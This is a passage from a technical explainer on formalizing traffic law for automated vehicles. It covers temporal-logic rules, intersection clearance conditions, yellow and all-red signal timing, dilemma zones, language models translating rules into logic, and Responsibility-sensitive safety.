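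The language describes everything from the driver's position, with variables such as "traffic light ahead" and "pedestrian with priority ahead", so the same formula works on any map. A formula that names individual traffic lights has to be rewritten for each intersection.

Article 38 concerns traffic lights. On green, vehicles "are allowed to pass". Sun and colleagues formalize this roughly as

G ((green ∧ lineWithin2 ∧ ¬priorityTrafficAhead) → F[0,2] (speed > 0.5)),

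where the interval counts time steps and the speed is in km/h. A vehicle near the line on green, with nobody ahead who has priority, must start moving within two steps. The law gives a permission and the formula imposes a duty. This lets the formula catch cars that sit at a green light for no reason, but it also condemns the car in the opening scene for waiting behind the line. The queue on the far side is in the way without having priority. In one of their own tests, Sun and colleagues count a car that stays behind a stationary vehicle at a green light as breaking Article 38.

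Article 53 of the same regulations requires drivers to wait outside an intersection when traffic ahead blocks it, so a driver in the opening scene who obeys Article 53 breaks the formula for Article 38. The formula would need an exception for a blocked exit. Sun and colleagues rate Article 53 as expressible and testable, and their language has a true-or-false variable for a traffic jam ahead. The variable's definition does not specify how much free space ends a jam, whereas the spatial formula compares that space with the car's length.

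Two countries' formulas for the yellow light can differ considerably. Article 38 lets vehicles that have crossed the stop line continue on yellow and makes no exception for a vehicle too close to stop. *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022), which describes a monitor for Chinese law, also interprets yellow as forbidding entry to every vehicle not yet in the intersection. Sun and colleagues require a vehicle within 3.5 m of the line on yellow to slow to below 0.5 km/h within three time steps.

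A car travelling at 15 m/s that is 20 m from the line when the light turns yellow cannot stop in time by braking at 4 m/s². Under the German rule, the driver may continue. Under the Chinese formula, the car is in violation as soon as it comes within 3.5 m of the line, because stopping from there would require braking at more than 3 g.

*Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) avoids this difficulty by restricting the form of the rules. Each rule pairs a braking condition like B(v) ≤ d with the situation in which it applies, and none uses "eventually" or "until". A vehicle's speed controller can enforce such rules directly, but they cannot express a duty to move off on green.

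### Occupancy between snapshots

Most monitors check only snapshots, and a fast car can cross a stop line between them. At ten snapshots a second, a car at 15 m/s moves 1.5 m between snapshots, so it can be 1.2 m before the line in one and 0.3 m past it in the next. The predicate passingLine, which requires the line to be less than 1 m ahead, is then never true, and the monitor would count the car as compliant even if it ran a stop sign. More frequent snapshots or a longer distance would fix this case, but would require more computation or introduce new errors elsewhere.

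*MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates occupancy continuously. It represents a vehicle's position as a stretch of lane as long as the vehicle's body. From the vehicle's speed and acceleration, it calculates all the lane the body will cover during a period, without sampling individual moments. It splits the future into branches only where the ego vehicle has a choice.

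In one example, a car travelling at 5 m/s approaches a fork. The vehicle in the left branch is also travelling at 5 m/s, and the one in the right branch at 2 m/s. The rule requires the car to be at least 2 s from a collision at current speeds. The program reports that the left branch is safe and that taking the right branch would break the rule. Each check takes 23 to 61 microseconds.

Continuous stretches of road suit the critical zone because the conflicting-green rule depends on whether the vehicle's body is in the zone while the other movement has green. Labzhaniia and colleagues have not applied the method to signals or intersections, and have not yet proved that the program computes its zones correctly. The verdicts also depend on a forecast that every other vehicle will keep its current acceleration.

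*Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) instead makes space coarser, modeling the road as a grid of cells. A formula can name a cell and refer to it later. With these operators, the no-stopping rule says that if our vehicle is on a crossing cell v at any step, it is not in v at the next step. The rule has no explicit speed threshold, but the cell size and time step create one. With 5 m cells and one step per second, a car moving at 2 m/s stays in the same cell for two or three steps and counts as stopped.

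The coarse grid lets a model checker search all possible drives. For two vehicles on a grid of 15 cells, there are about 580 billion possible drives of up to five steps. If each vehicle can only stay put or move one cell forward, Tulcan and colleagues' best algorithm checks fewer than 77,000. They tested it on one intersection where one road has priority. Their other driving scenarios are mostly on highways. They intend it for offline work such as generating test cases.

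### Language models as translators

Writing these formulas by hand is slow, and researchers have tried to automate it with large language models. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, a system that translates rules from the StVO and the Vienna Convention into MTL. Using GPT-4 prompted to reason step by step, it translated 72.91% of the rules correctly.

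Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, gave GPT-4.1 twenty rules that German courts had derived from the solid white line. The target was Prolog, a programming language based on logic. They compared three methods:

| Method | Correct translations |
|---|---|
| Four-stage prompt: identify the parts of the rule, describe the traffic scene, map it to logic, write the code | 15 of 20 |
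| Plain English rule, with 19 worked examples | 12 of 20 |
| Rule rewritten in simplified, near-logical English, with 19 worked examples | 11 of 20 |

The ranking is tentative because the first method beat the second by only three rules and the team judged correctness by hand. Models from late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-4.1 and may do better.

The kinds of error are more useful to a rule writer than the totals. In a rule about a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left, the plain-English method turned "or" into "and". No method captured the rule that a driver must not start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. For vague terms such as a safe distance, the model often produced a predicate with that name but no number, so a person still had to concretize the term.

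Rules about time fared badly for a different reason. Prolog has no temporal operators, and the model tended to turn instructions such as "Stop until the light turns green" into a permanent ban, so a car that obeyed would never leave the line. MTL can express when the duty ends, but a model could still choose the wrong operator and produce a valid formula with the wrong meaning.

If errors were independent, a translator with 73% accuracy per rule would get all 14 UK junction rules right about once in 80 attempts. A human therefore still has to check that each formula means the same as the original rule, since a syntax check would miss most of these errors.

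*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses a language model to rank possible driving actions, such as stopping in the current lane, rather than to translate the law. A program turns each action into a temporal-logic formula, combines it with traffic rules that people have already formalized, and calculates whether any safe trajectory satisfies both. If none of the proposed actions passes, the vehicle follows a fail-safe plan.

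## When a vehicle can safely enter

The conflicting-green rule and the no-stopping rule describe where a car must not be, but a driver also has to know when to brake. Suppose a car follows a queue into an intersection and the queue stops. If the car stops too, it breaks the no-stopping rule immediately and the conflicting-green rule a few seconds later, when the cross traffic gets a green light. With the queue ahead and another car behind, the driver cannot comply with both rules.

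A car's last chance to comply with the occupancy rules comes before it reaches the stop line. At 15 m/s it needs 33 m to stop, so once it is closer than that, it cannot avoid entering the intersection. A designer therefore has to turn the occupancy rules into an entry test that the car checks while it can still stop. Passing the test must guarantee that the car can lawfully leave on the far side.

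### Caution and progress

Bozga and Sifakis build such a test into a driving policy with two phases. In the caution phase, the car drives as if a wall stood at the stop line. It goes as fast as the speed limit allows but always keeps B(v) ≤ d, where d is the distance to the line. On every control cycle, the software also checks the clearance condition, which at a traffic light has four parts:

- The light is green.
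- The car would reach the line within T_y.
- The car would leave the critical zone within T_y + T_ar.
- No vehicle from another approach is in the intersection, apart from vehicles standing still at their own entries.

If any of the four parts fails, the car stays in the caution phase and stops at the line if necessary. As soon as all four hold, it commits to crossing and enters the progress phase. It then crosses as quickly as it can while remaining able to stop behind the vehicle ahead. It does not return to the caution phase, even if the light turns yellow.

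The two time limits cover the worst case. The car can detect a green light but not how long it will last, so the software assumes that yellow begins immediately after the decision. In that case, a car that reaches the line within T_y enters before red, and a car that leaves the zone within T_y + T_ar is gone before the cross traffic gets its green. If the green lasts longer, the car has more time.

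A 5 m car approaches a 20 m wide intersection at 15 m/s, with a yellow of 3 s and an all-red of 2 s. To clear the intersection, the car has to travel 25 m past the line. At 45 m before the line, it needs 3 s to enter and 4.7 s to clear. These times are within the 3 s yellow and the 5 s total of yellow and all-red, so the car commits to crossing there. It would not have had to brake until 33 m before the line, so it crosses without slowing down.

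The fourth part works poorly for permissive left turns. Oncoming cars would have to wait at their line while a driver in the middle of the intersection waits to turn left, although the turning driver must give way to them. Like the conflicting-green rule, the policy suits movements that the signals separate completely.

In the simulations for *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, accidents happened mainly because real autopilots overestimated what the vehicle could do as it went from approaching the intersection to crossing it.

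### The vehicle ahead

The predicted crossing time already accounts for a blocked exit, so the clearance condition has no separate test for one. The program simulates the drive step by step, with the car following the vehicle ahead, and assumes that this vehicle stays where it is. If the vehicle does move on, the car crosses in the same time or less, so a prediction within the limits remains valid. If the vehicle is standing inside the critical zone, the simulated car stops behind it and never leaves the zone. The predicted time is then infinite, so the condition fails and the real car waits at the line, which enforces the no-stopping rule.

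In the opening scene, 3 m of road is free beyond the intersection. Suppose the 4.5 m car is 33 m from the line at 15 m/s, with a yellow of 3 s and an all-red of 2 s. The simulated car starts braking 10 m before the line, crosses the line after 2.3 s and reaches the far edge after 4.6 s. If the program uses only the 20 m width of the intersection, the car passes the test, enters, and stops with its rear in the path of the cross traffic. If the program adds the car's length, the front bumper must get 24.5 m past the line. The queue stops it at 23 m, so the condition fails until the queue moves up.

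Another vehicle can still take the space beyond the intersection after the car has committed to crossing. Bozga and Sifakis assume that junctions and merging points lie well apart, so no side road joins just past the intersection. In a city, however, a car park exit often joins there. A driver could also change lanes into the gap. Their test for lane changes requires only that the vehicle behind has room to stop, and that vehicle may have to stop inside the critical zone.

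Assuming that the vehicle ahead stands still is safe but requires a large gap. Our simulated car, travelling at 15 m/s, has to decide 33 m before the line. At that point the vehicle ahead must already be a few metres past the zone, or our car will not get out within 5 s. The required gap is about 61 m, or roughly four seconds, twice the two seconds that driving instructors commonly recommend. A car that follows more closely has to slow down at a green light, which is the kind of over-caution that Bozga and Sifakis warn against. A designer could instead assume that the vehicle ahead brakes to a halt from its present speed. This adds that vehicle's braking distance to the available space, but the result is only as reliable as the estimate of how hard that vehicle can brake.

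### Yield signs and all-way stops

At a yield sign no signal holds back the other traffic, so the condition depends on the distance of the nearest vehicle on the priority road. Let t be the ego vehicle's predicted time to get out of the zone, V_a the speed limit on the priority road and d_a the other vehicle's distance from the crossing point. The ego vehicle may commit if

V_a·t + B(V_a) ≤ d_a.

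If the other vehicle keeps to the speed limit, it can travel at most V_a·t while the ego vehicle crosses. It would then need a further distance B(V_a) to stop.

If the 5 m car starts from rest at the sign and accelerates at 2.5 m/s², the maximum in Bozga and Sifakis's examples, it needs 4.5 s to cover 25 m. With a limit of 15 m/s on the priority road, the other vehicle must be at least 100 m away, which is the 67 m it can travel in that time plus 33 m for braking. The braking distance also leaves some room for speeding. A vehicle approaching at 20 m/s from 100 m away is still about 11 m short of the crossing point when the car clears the intersection.

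If the priority road looks empty, the software assumes that a vehicle travelling at the speed limit is just out of sight. A car that needs 100 m of visible road to enter would therefore wait forever if a hedge limited its view to 60 m. A human driver would edge forward to see farther, but the policy has no such step, so a designer would have to add one or keep the car away from such junctions. The same inequality applies to merging into a priority road, with t as the time to reach the merging point.

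At an all-way stop, where every approach has a stop sign, the car first stops at the line. It then waits until the intersection is clear and every other waiting vehicle stopped after it did. Two vehicles that stop at the same instant would block each other, so Bozga and Sifakis suggest breaking ties with a fixed priority order among the entries. The condition does not include crossing time, so a designer must also add a check for room on the far side.

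### The dilemma zone

The inequalities in the traffic-light test are much older than automated driving. In *The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow*, General Motors researchers Gazis, Herman and Maradudin (1960) found that badly timed signals can make it impossible for a driver to obey a yellow light while keeping to the speed limit.

Suppose the light turns yellow when a car is at distance d from the line, travelling at speed v, and let t_r be the driver's reaction time. The driver can stop before the line if

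d ≥ v·t_r + v²/(2b).

At constant speed, the driver can enter before red and clear the zone before the cross traffic's green if

d ≤ v·T_y and d ≤ v·(T_y + T_ar) − (w + L),

where w is the length of the zone and L the length of the car. If the shortest distance for stopping is greater than the longest distance for going, the positions between them form the dilemma zone. A driver there can neither stop in time nor cross in time.

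The table applies this to the 5 m car at the 20 m intersection, assuming a 3 s yellow, a 2 s all-red, braking at 3.4 m/s² and no reaction time.

| Speed | Can stop from | Can enter before red from | Can clear before cross green from | Dilemma zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 3.7 m or more | 15 m or less | 0 m | The last 3.7 m |
| 15 m/s | 33 m or more | 45 m or less | 50 m or less | None |
| 25 m/s | 92 m or more | 75 m or less | 100 m or less | 75 m to 92 m |

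At 25 m/s, the yellow is too short. At 5 m/s, the yellow is long enough, but the car needs the full 5 s to cover the 25 m past the line, so it clears in time only if it has already reached the line when yellow begins. With these timings, the dilemma zone exists below about 6 m/s and above about 20 m/s.

A reaction time of 1 s lengthens the stopping distance but doesn't change the other two distances, because a driver who continues at the same speed doesn't need to react. At 15 m/s, the car then needs 48 m to stop but can enter before red only from 45 m or less. This creates a 3 m dilemma zone, where there was none without the reaction time. Software reacts faster than a person, so an automated car may have no dilemma zone at a light where human drivers have one.

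Accelerating can help the slow car. If it starts 3.7 m before the line at 5 m/s and accelerates at 2.5 m/s², it clears the zone in 3.2 s, well within the 5 s. Gazis and colleagues likewise found that drivers below the speed limit can sometimes escape by speeding up to it. A driver already at the limit would have to exceed it, and if the yellow is short enough, even full power will not get the car across. Gazis and colleagues estimated that an average good car of the time, traveling at 65 mph, could accelerate at only 0.08 g, or 0.8 m/s².

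A car that follows Bozga and Sifakis's policy never gets caught in the dilemma zone, because it slows down before reaching it. At 25 m/s, the car has to start braking 92 m from the line, because it is 3.7 s away and the clearance condition fails. The condition first holds when the car has slowed to about 20 m/s, 61 m from the line, if the program assumes constant speed, or about 22 m/s, 74 m from the line, if the program lets the car speed up again at 2.5 m/s². Either way, the car brakes briefly at a green light because the yellow is too short for the road's speed.

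At 15 m/s with no reaction time, a driver between 33 m and 45 m from the line can either stop or go. Traffic engineers call this stretch an option zone or, confusingly, a type II dilemma zone. They usually define it as the distances at which 10% to 90% of drivers stop, which most studies put at about 2.5 to 5.5 s of travel from the line. Longer yellows do not remove it, because drivers still choose differently. If one driver stops and the driver behind expected to go, the second may hit the first.

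### How engineers set the yellow and the all-red

Gazis and colleagues had no all-red interval in their model, so the car had to be out of the intersection when the yellow ended. For that, the yellow must last at least

t_r + v/(2b) + (w + L)/v.

The minimum yellow time is the sum of the reaction time, the time to cover the braking distance at constant speed, and the time to cross. For a car at 45 mph (20 m/s), a 65 ft intersection and a hard stop at half of g, the calculated minimum was 4.28 s. Real signals around Detroit were then timed. Of the 15 approaches with a calculated minimum, only two had a long enough yellow, even for a driver who reacts in 0.75 s and brakes that hard, and one of those two passed only for the narrower of its two widths. Some of the others missed by less than a tenth of a second.

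Modern practice splits the formula between the two intervals. In the version that McGee, Moriarty and colleagues (2011), in *Guidelines for Timing Yellow and Red Intervals at Signalized Intersections*, recommend for US roads, the intervals on a level road are

T_y = t_r + v/(2b) and T_ar = (w + L)/v.

On a slope, the calculation adds the pull of gravity to the braking rate, so each 1% of downhill grade lengthens the yellow by about 0.1 s. Video of about 7,500 vehicles on more than 80 approaches in five states supported the customary values of 1 s for reaction time and 10 ft/s² (3.05 m/s²) for braking. For the car at 15 m/s, these values give a yellow of 3.5 s. Braking at the 3.4 m/s² used above gives 3.2 s, which is why the 3 s yellow left a small dilemma zone once the driver took a second to react.

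Faster cars need a longer yellow and a shorter all-red. Engineers normally use the 85th-percentile speed, which only 15% of drivers exceed, for both intervals, so the yellow is long enough for most drivers but the all-red is too short for slow ones. If the all-red formula gives 1 s at 25 m/s, a car crossing the same intersection at 5 m/s needs 5 s. McGee and colleagues note that one handbook suggests considering the speed that only 15% of drivers stay below, particularly at wide intersections. The all-red can also be too short for long vehicles, because the formula assumes a 20 ft vehicle. A 73.5 ft truck at 15 m/s needs another 1.1 s.

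McGee and colleagues also recommend subtracting one second from the calculated all-red. The first driver in a queue took about 1.1 s to start after the light turned green and about 4.1 s to reach the nearest point of conflict, so the cross traffic arrives well after the last car has gone. The reduction may be reasonable traffic engineering, but it makes lawful drivers break the conflicting-green rule. A 5 m car that enters at 15 m/s in the last instant of yellow needs 1.7 s to leave the zone. With the reduction, the all-red lasts 0.7 s, so the car is still in the zone for the first second of the cross traffic's green. The measured delay is for drivers who start from a standstill, so it does not protect against a driver who is still moving when they reach the line as the light changes.

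Turning cars complicate the calculation because they slow down before they enter. In 2020 the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE), a professional body, recommended a longer yellow for them. Baltimore Metropolitan Council's *Summary of Guidelines for Determining TS Change Clearance Intervals by ITE* gives the formula, which for a level road and in metric units becomes

T_y = t_r + (v − v_E)/b + v_E/(2b),

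where v_E is the speed at which the car enters the intersection. The formula follows a driver who is exactly one stopping distance from the line when yellow begins. The driver reacts, slows at rate b to the turning speed, and covers the remaining distance at that speed. For a car that slows from 15 to 7 m/s at 3.4 m/s², it gives 4.4 s instead of 3.2 s.

Engineers disagree about this extension. Cesme, Stevanovic and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Interval Pooled Fund Study*, report that it can produce yellows longer than the 6 s maximum in US guidance. The extension also assumes that turning drivers keep their full approach speed until they have reacted to the yellow, but practitioners believe that drivers are already slowing gently for the turn. ITE's *An Update on Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Intervals* (2023) reports a strong need for primary data to test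 the formula. This dispute over human habits does not apply to an automated car. Bozga and Sifakis's simulated drive includes the speed limits ahead, so if the map gives a lower limit for the turn, the predicted time includes the slowdown.

Seventy years of research have produced no consensus on the calculation, according to Cesme and colleagues. Some agencies use the formulas above, some divide the approach speed in miles per hour by ten, and some use one value everywhere. Two studies give the single value some support. They found that a yellow of 4 to 5 s let 95% of the drivers who chose to go reach the line, whatever their speed. The choice matters for safety. Guidelines from CDOT, Colorado's transport department, cite studies in which total crashes fell by 8% to 14% after engineers retimed the intervals with similar methods. Because there is no standard, an automated car cannot work out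 T_y from the speed limit.

### Laws on entering during yellow

Under a "permissive" yellow law, a driver may enter at any time during yellow and may still be in the intersection when the light turns red. McGee and colleagues counted 37 US states with such a law in 2011. In another nine, a driver could enter on yellow only if stopping was impossible or unsafe, a rule similar to Germany's. The remaining four (Louisiana, Rhode Island, Tennessee and West Virginia) forbade entry on yellow unless the driver could clear the intersection before red.

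State laws differ in the option zone. For example, suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s is 40 m from the line when the light turns yellow. It needs 33 m to stop, so it can either stop or enter before red. In the 37 permissive states the driver may do either, but in the nine states the driver must stop.

Bozga and Sifakis's policy assumes a permissive law. The car in the example committed at 45 m, so it drives on when yellow appears at 40 m, which would be illegal in the nine states or Germany because it could still stop. A small change fixes this: the car stays in the caution phase until 33 m from the line, the last point at which it can still stop, and commits only if the clearance condition holds there. The change does not slow the car, because the caution phase does not require braking any earlier. If yellow appears before the car reaches 33 m, it stops. If yellow appears later, the car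 can no longer stop, and the law lets it continue.

In the four strict states, the car has to clear the zone within T_y alone, which is the problem that Gazis and colleagues originally posed. With a 3 s yellow and no reaction time, the car at 15 m/s can clear the zone only from 20 m away or less but needs 33 m to stop, so there is a dilemma zone 13 m long. The yellow would have to last 3.9 s to remove it. McGee and colleagues report that engineers applying strict laws typically put all three terms of the formula into the yellow.

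### When the car does not know the timing

The clearance condition depends on the yellow duration T_y and the all-red duration T_ar, and a traffic light displays neither in advance. A car can use low estimates. These may make it slow down or wait unnecessarily, but with high estimates it may still be in the zone when the cross traffic starts. In the US, the low estimate for the yellow is the 3 s minimum. The all-red is optional, so the safe estimate for it is zero.

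Under these assumptions, the 5 m car must reach the line and clear the zone within 3 s of committing, which is impossible at any constant speed. At every green light, a car that arrives at 15 m/s has to slow to about 10 m/s by the time it is 16 m from the line, then accelerate across at 2.5 m/s². A car could instead store the timings that it or other cars measured on earlier visits, but it would need some way to learn when an engineer retimes the signal.

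Sometimes a car first sees the light when it is already yellow, for example because a truck was in the way. The full length of the yellow then doesn't tell it how much time is left before red. Petnga and Austin, in *Safe Traffic Intersections*, say the car needs to know that remaining time, its stopping distance, and its travel time to the light. They represent the unsafe combinations of these values as regions in a three-dimensional space, called dilemma tubes. A car whose state lies inside a tube has no good option of its own and needs outside help. A cautious car that doesn't know the remaining time has to assume that red is imminent and stop if it can.

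Grembek and colleagues describe a standard message, signal phase and timing (SPaT), that equipped intersections broadcast every 100 ms. It contains the current signals for all approaches and an estimate of when they will change. A car that receives it can determine which conflicting movements have green, even if those lights are out of its view.

The countdown helps most with slow vehicles. An 18 m bus standing at the line of the 20 m intersection has to travel 38 m to clear the zone. Even accelerating at 2.5 m/s², it needs 5.5 s, longer than the 5 s of yellow and all-red. Since the clearance condition assumes that yellow could begin at once, the bus never passes the test and waits through every green. If the signal guarantees another 10 s of green, the bus has 15 s before the cross traffic starts, so it can go.

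A car can rely only on the green time that the signal guarantees, because many signals are traffic-actuated. They lengthen or shorten the green according to the vehicles they detect, so the signal's message can only estimate when the green will end. A car that relies on the most likely time will sometimes be wrong. The entry test needs the earliest time at which the green could end, and if the signal guarantees no further green, the car must assume that yellow may begin at once.

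Grembek and colleagues argue that broadcasting a warning of the coming yellow light could have prevented the 2017 crash in Tempe. The stopped cars that hid the Volvo from the Honda's driver also hid the Honda from the Volvo until the Volvo was about 3 m from the stop line. At 38 mph, the Volvo needed about 15 m to stop, even braking at 1 g. They say a warning several seconds earlier would have let the Volvo slow down enough to detect the Honda in time. Bozga and Sifakis's clearance condition would also have kept the Volvo from committing to cross while the Honda was in the intersection, but only if the Volvo's software had data showing the Honda there.

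## Responsibility-sensitive safety at intersections

The clearance condition determines when a car may commit to crossing, but it relies on other drivers obeying their signals. A car that enters lawfully can still meet one that ran a red light. Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) covers such encounters by defining the duties any two drivers have to each other at every moment, including the duties of a driver with the right of way toward someone who has just violated it.

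### The duty of care as mathematics

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua start from tort law, the law on harm that one person does to another. Its duty of care requires anyone whose actions could hurt others to take reasonable care. Courts decide case by case what was reasonable, usually after a crash, but a program needs a numerical definition beforehand.

RSS is one interpretation of this duty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted it to agree with human judgement, allow normal rather than timid driving, and let engineers prove that a car complies. Proving compliance is difficult if a seemingly harmless move can make a crash unavoidable ten seconds later, because nobody could approve the move without working through everything that might follow. RSS therefore uses conditions that a car can check from the present positions and speeds.

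The aim is not a car that never crashes. On a highway, a car with neighbours in front, behind and on both sides can do nothing if they all close in, and the only way to rule this out is to stay parked. The target is a car that never causes a crash and that makes up for reasonable mistakes by others. RSS builds on five common-sense rules:

1. Never run into the car ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when you move into their lane.
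3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless doing so would lead to a different one.

### The safe distance behind another car

The first rule becomes a minimum distance. A rear car follows a front car in the same lane, and the worst case is that the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react. In the worst case it spends that time accelerating, and afterwards it brakes only moderately. The distance is safe if the rear car still stops in time:

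d_min = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time, b_min is the least braking it owes, and b_max is the hardest braking it has to expect from the front car.

The first term is the distance the rear car would cover during the response time at its current speed. The second adds the extra distance it covers by accelerating during that time. The third is its braking distance from v_r + a·ρ, its speed at the end of the response time. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance, because the front car also moves forward before it stops.

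With a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car, the first three terms are 7.5 m, 0.25 m and 32 m when the rear car is doing 15 m/s. Their sum, 39.75 m, is the safe distance behind a stopped car. If the front car is doing 10 m/s, it needs 6.25 m to stop, so the safe distance is 33.5 m. If both cars are doing 15 m/s, the safe distance is 25.7 m, or 1.7 s of travel. Mobileye describes the two-second rule as a way for people to keep such a distance without calculating it.

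Under RSS, the safe distance between two cars heading towards each other in one lane is the sum of their stopping distances, with the wrong-way driver required to brake harder than the one in the correct lane. Similarly, the safe sideways distance allows both cars to drift towards each other during the response time, after which each must stop its sideways movement with a small margin left between them.

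### Danger, response and responsibility

A situation is dangerous when the distance along the road and the sideways distance are both unsafe. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are too close along the road, but they are not in danger as long as each keeps to its lane. The danger threshold is the moment the current dangerous period began.

The proper response depends on which distance was the last to become unsafe. If one car was catching up with another in its lane, the rear car must act. During the response time it may do anything except accelerate by more than a, and it must then brake by at least b_min until the distance is safe again. If it stops first, it must not start again while the danger lasts. The front car must not brake harder than b_max. If the cars were side by side and one drifted across, the drifting car must stop moving sideways.

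After a crash, any driver who did not give the proper response is responsible, so both can be. Suppose our car, at 15 m/s, closes to 33.5 m behind the car doing 10 m/s. Half a second later, our car must be braking by at least 4 m/s². If it brakes by 3 m/s² and hits the other car, our car is responsible. If it brakes by 4 m/s² and still hits the other car because that car braked by 9 m/s², the front driver is responsible.

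The fifth rule adds a duty for the car that is not at fault. If the other driver fails to respond, that car must brake or swerve to avoid a collision when it can, provided that this doesn't violate its duties to anyone else.

The proof that proper responses prevent collisions is an induction over time. No situation is dangerous at the start, and two cars cannot collide without first entering a dangerous period. Just before such a period begins, the distance between them is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the safe distance so that the proper response would be enough even against the worst the other car may do. The dangerous period therefore ends without a collision, either because the distance is safe again or because the rear car has stopped. A stopped car waits until it is safe to move. The same argument then applies to each later dangerous period, so it covers the whole drive.

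The proof covers pairs of cars, but a car in traffic has many neighbours. Each neighbour may require an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. RSS does not require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind. If it did, a car might have to brake for the vehicle ahead and accelerate for the one behind. Because the RSS limits are compatible, no cars will collide if they all comply, a result Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia".

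### Routes that cross

The formula assumes a front car and a rear car in one lane. At an intersection, the routes have different shapes, and one route's forward direction may be the other's sideways direction. When a car approaches a stop sign on a side road, its full speed counts as sideways speed toward the main road's lane. Under the rules so far, a driver on the main road would have to slow down for it every time.

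RSS therefore takes priority into account. It considers the distance between the cars safe if any of three cases applies, and the case that applied just before the danger threshold determines who has to brake.

| Case | The distance is safe if | Who must brake when it no longer is |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping short | The car without priority can still stop before it reaches the other's route | The car without priority |
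| One car ahead | The car nearer the crossing could brake hard, and the other could still stop behind it | The car farther from the crossing, even if it has priority |
| Separate times | The periods in which the two cars could reach the crossing point do not overlap | Both cars |

The second case ranks the two cars by their distance from the area where their routes overlap and compares them as if one were following the other in the same lane.

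Suppose our car is on the main road at 15 m/s and another car approaches on a side road at 10 m/s, with the same parameters as before. The side car can stop before reaching our route if it is at least 20.4 m away. Once it is 20 m away, it can no longer do so, and the first case no longer applies. What happens next depends on where our car is.

If our car is 40 m from the crossing, it is only 20 m "behind" the side car, less than the 33.5 m it needs, so the situation is dangerous. Just before it became dangerous, the side car could still have stopped, so its driver must brake. Our car may drive on normally unless the side driver fails to respond.

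If our car is 60 m from the crossing, the difference is 40 m, which is safe under the second case, so the side driver may go. The difference shrinks by 5 m every second. After 1.3 s it reaches 33.5 m, and from then on our car has to respond even though it is on the priority road. If our car fails to respond and hits the side car, it is responsible under RSS and the side driver is not.

The third case covers slow, unclear situations. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* gives the example of a car that halts at a stop sign and then creeps into the junction. RSS calculates the earliest and latest time each car could reach the point where their paths cross. When the two periods begin to overlap, both cars must brake, unless one can steer around the other.

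Where neither route has priority, as at an all-way stop, the first case requires both cars to be able to stop short, and both must brake when this condition fails. The rule needs no extra definition here, but it does not decide who goes first.

### The car stuck on red

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the simple rule that if one driver has a green light and the other a red, the driver with the red light is to blame for a collision. They consider a car stuck in the middle of an intersection, whose route now has a red light. Another car approaches on green from far enough away to stop. Its driver is still expected to stop rather than hit the stationary car.

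Responsibility-sensitive safety gives a route with a green light priority over a route with a red one. A traffic light then works like a stop sign that switches between routes, so the same three cases apply. A car stuck in the intersection when cross traffic gets a green light is already in the other car's path, so it counts as the car ahead. At 15 m/s, the driver with the green light must respond once the stuck car is 39.75 m away. A driver who approaches from 60 m away and hits it is therefore responsible for the crash. This applies the principle that "right of way is given, not taken". German case law similarly obliges cross traffic to wait for drivers who are still clearing the intersection.

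Who is responsible changes if the other car runs the red light at the last moment, for example when our car is 25 m away. Until then the other car could have stayed out of our car's path, so the first case applied, and the driver facing the red light has the duty to brake. The fifth rule still requires our car to avoid the crash if it can. If it reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 21.6 m, so it must brake and shares the responsibility if it doesn't.

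The traffic-light rule applies only when one route has a green light and the other has a red, so no route has priority during the all-red interval. A car that entered on late yellow is then the car ahead of anyone who starts to move, which protects it in most cases. The RSS rules don't depend on how the car entered the intersection, and they include no counterpart to the no-stopping rule.

Mobileye applied the three cases to a typology of 37 crash types by the US road safety agency NHTSA, leaving out those with only one vehicle, such as mechanical failures. The 37 types cover about 99.4% of crashes involving light vehicles. In one of the remaining types, a driver at a junction without signals turns left across oncoming traffic. If the oncoming car had enough distance to stop when the turning car entered its lane, RSS puts the whole blame on the oncoming driver.

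This seems too lenient on the turning driver, who took a right of way that nobody had given. Mobileye concedes that people would often assign that driver part of the blame. It answers that RSS never clears the automated car where people would blame it. The automated car brakes for intruders when it has priority, and can merge assertively but safely when it doesn't.

The first half of the answer holds, but the second half seems to contradict the claim. If an automated car turns left in front of a driver 45 m away who then fails to brake, people would partly blame the automated car, but under RSS it is not at fault. The German left-turn rule, as Maierhofer and colleagues formalized it, is stricter because the turning car must not make the oncoming car brake at all. RSS permits a manoeuvre that is safe as long as the other driver pays attention. Whether the law should permit it is a question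 about fairness, which the collision proof does not settle.

#### Pedestrians and hidden traffic

At a crosswalk with signals, the pedestrian light determines who has priority. If a pedestrian is standing at a red light, an approaching driver with a green light may assume that the pedestrian will stay there. If the pedestrian steps out while the car is still at a safe distance, the driver must brake. If the pedestrian steps out later and the car cannot stop, the driver is not responsible.

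Responsibility-sensitive safety also defines safe distances for pedestrians. With a response time of 0.5 s and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², the safe distance for a standing pedestrian is 0.5 m. For one running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state roughly 15 m, but their formula gives about 5 m with the same values.

The fourth rule concerns traffic that a driver cannot see. When a driver leaves a side road beside a tall building, a car just out of sight could always be going fast enough to hit them. RSS lets the driver assume that hidden vehicles stay below a speed limit that depends on the place and on who has priority. In return, drivers whom others may not see must keep to that limit.

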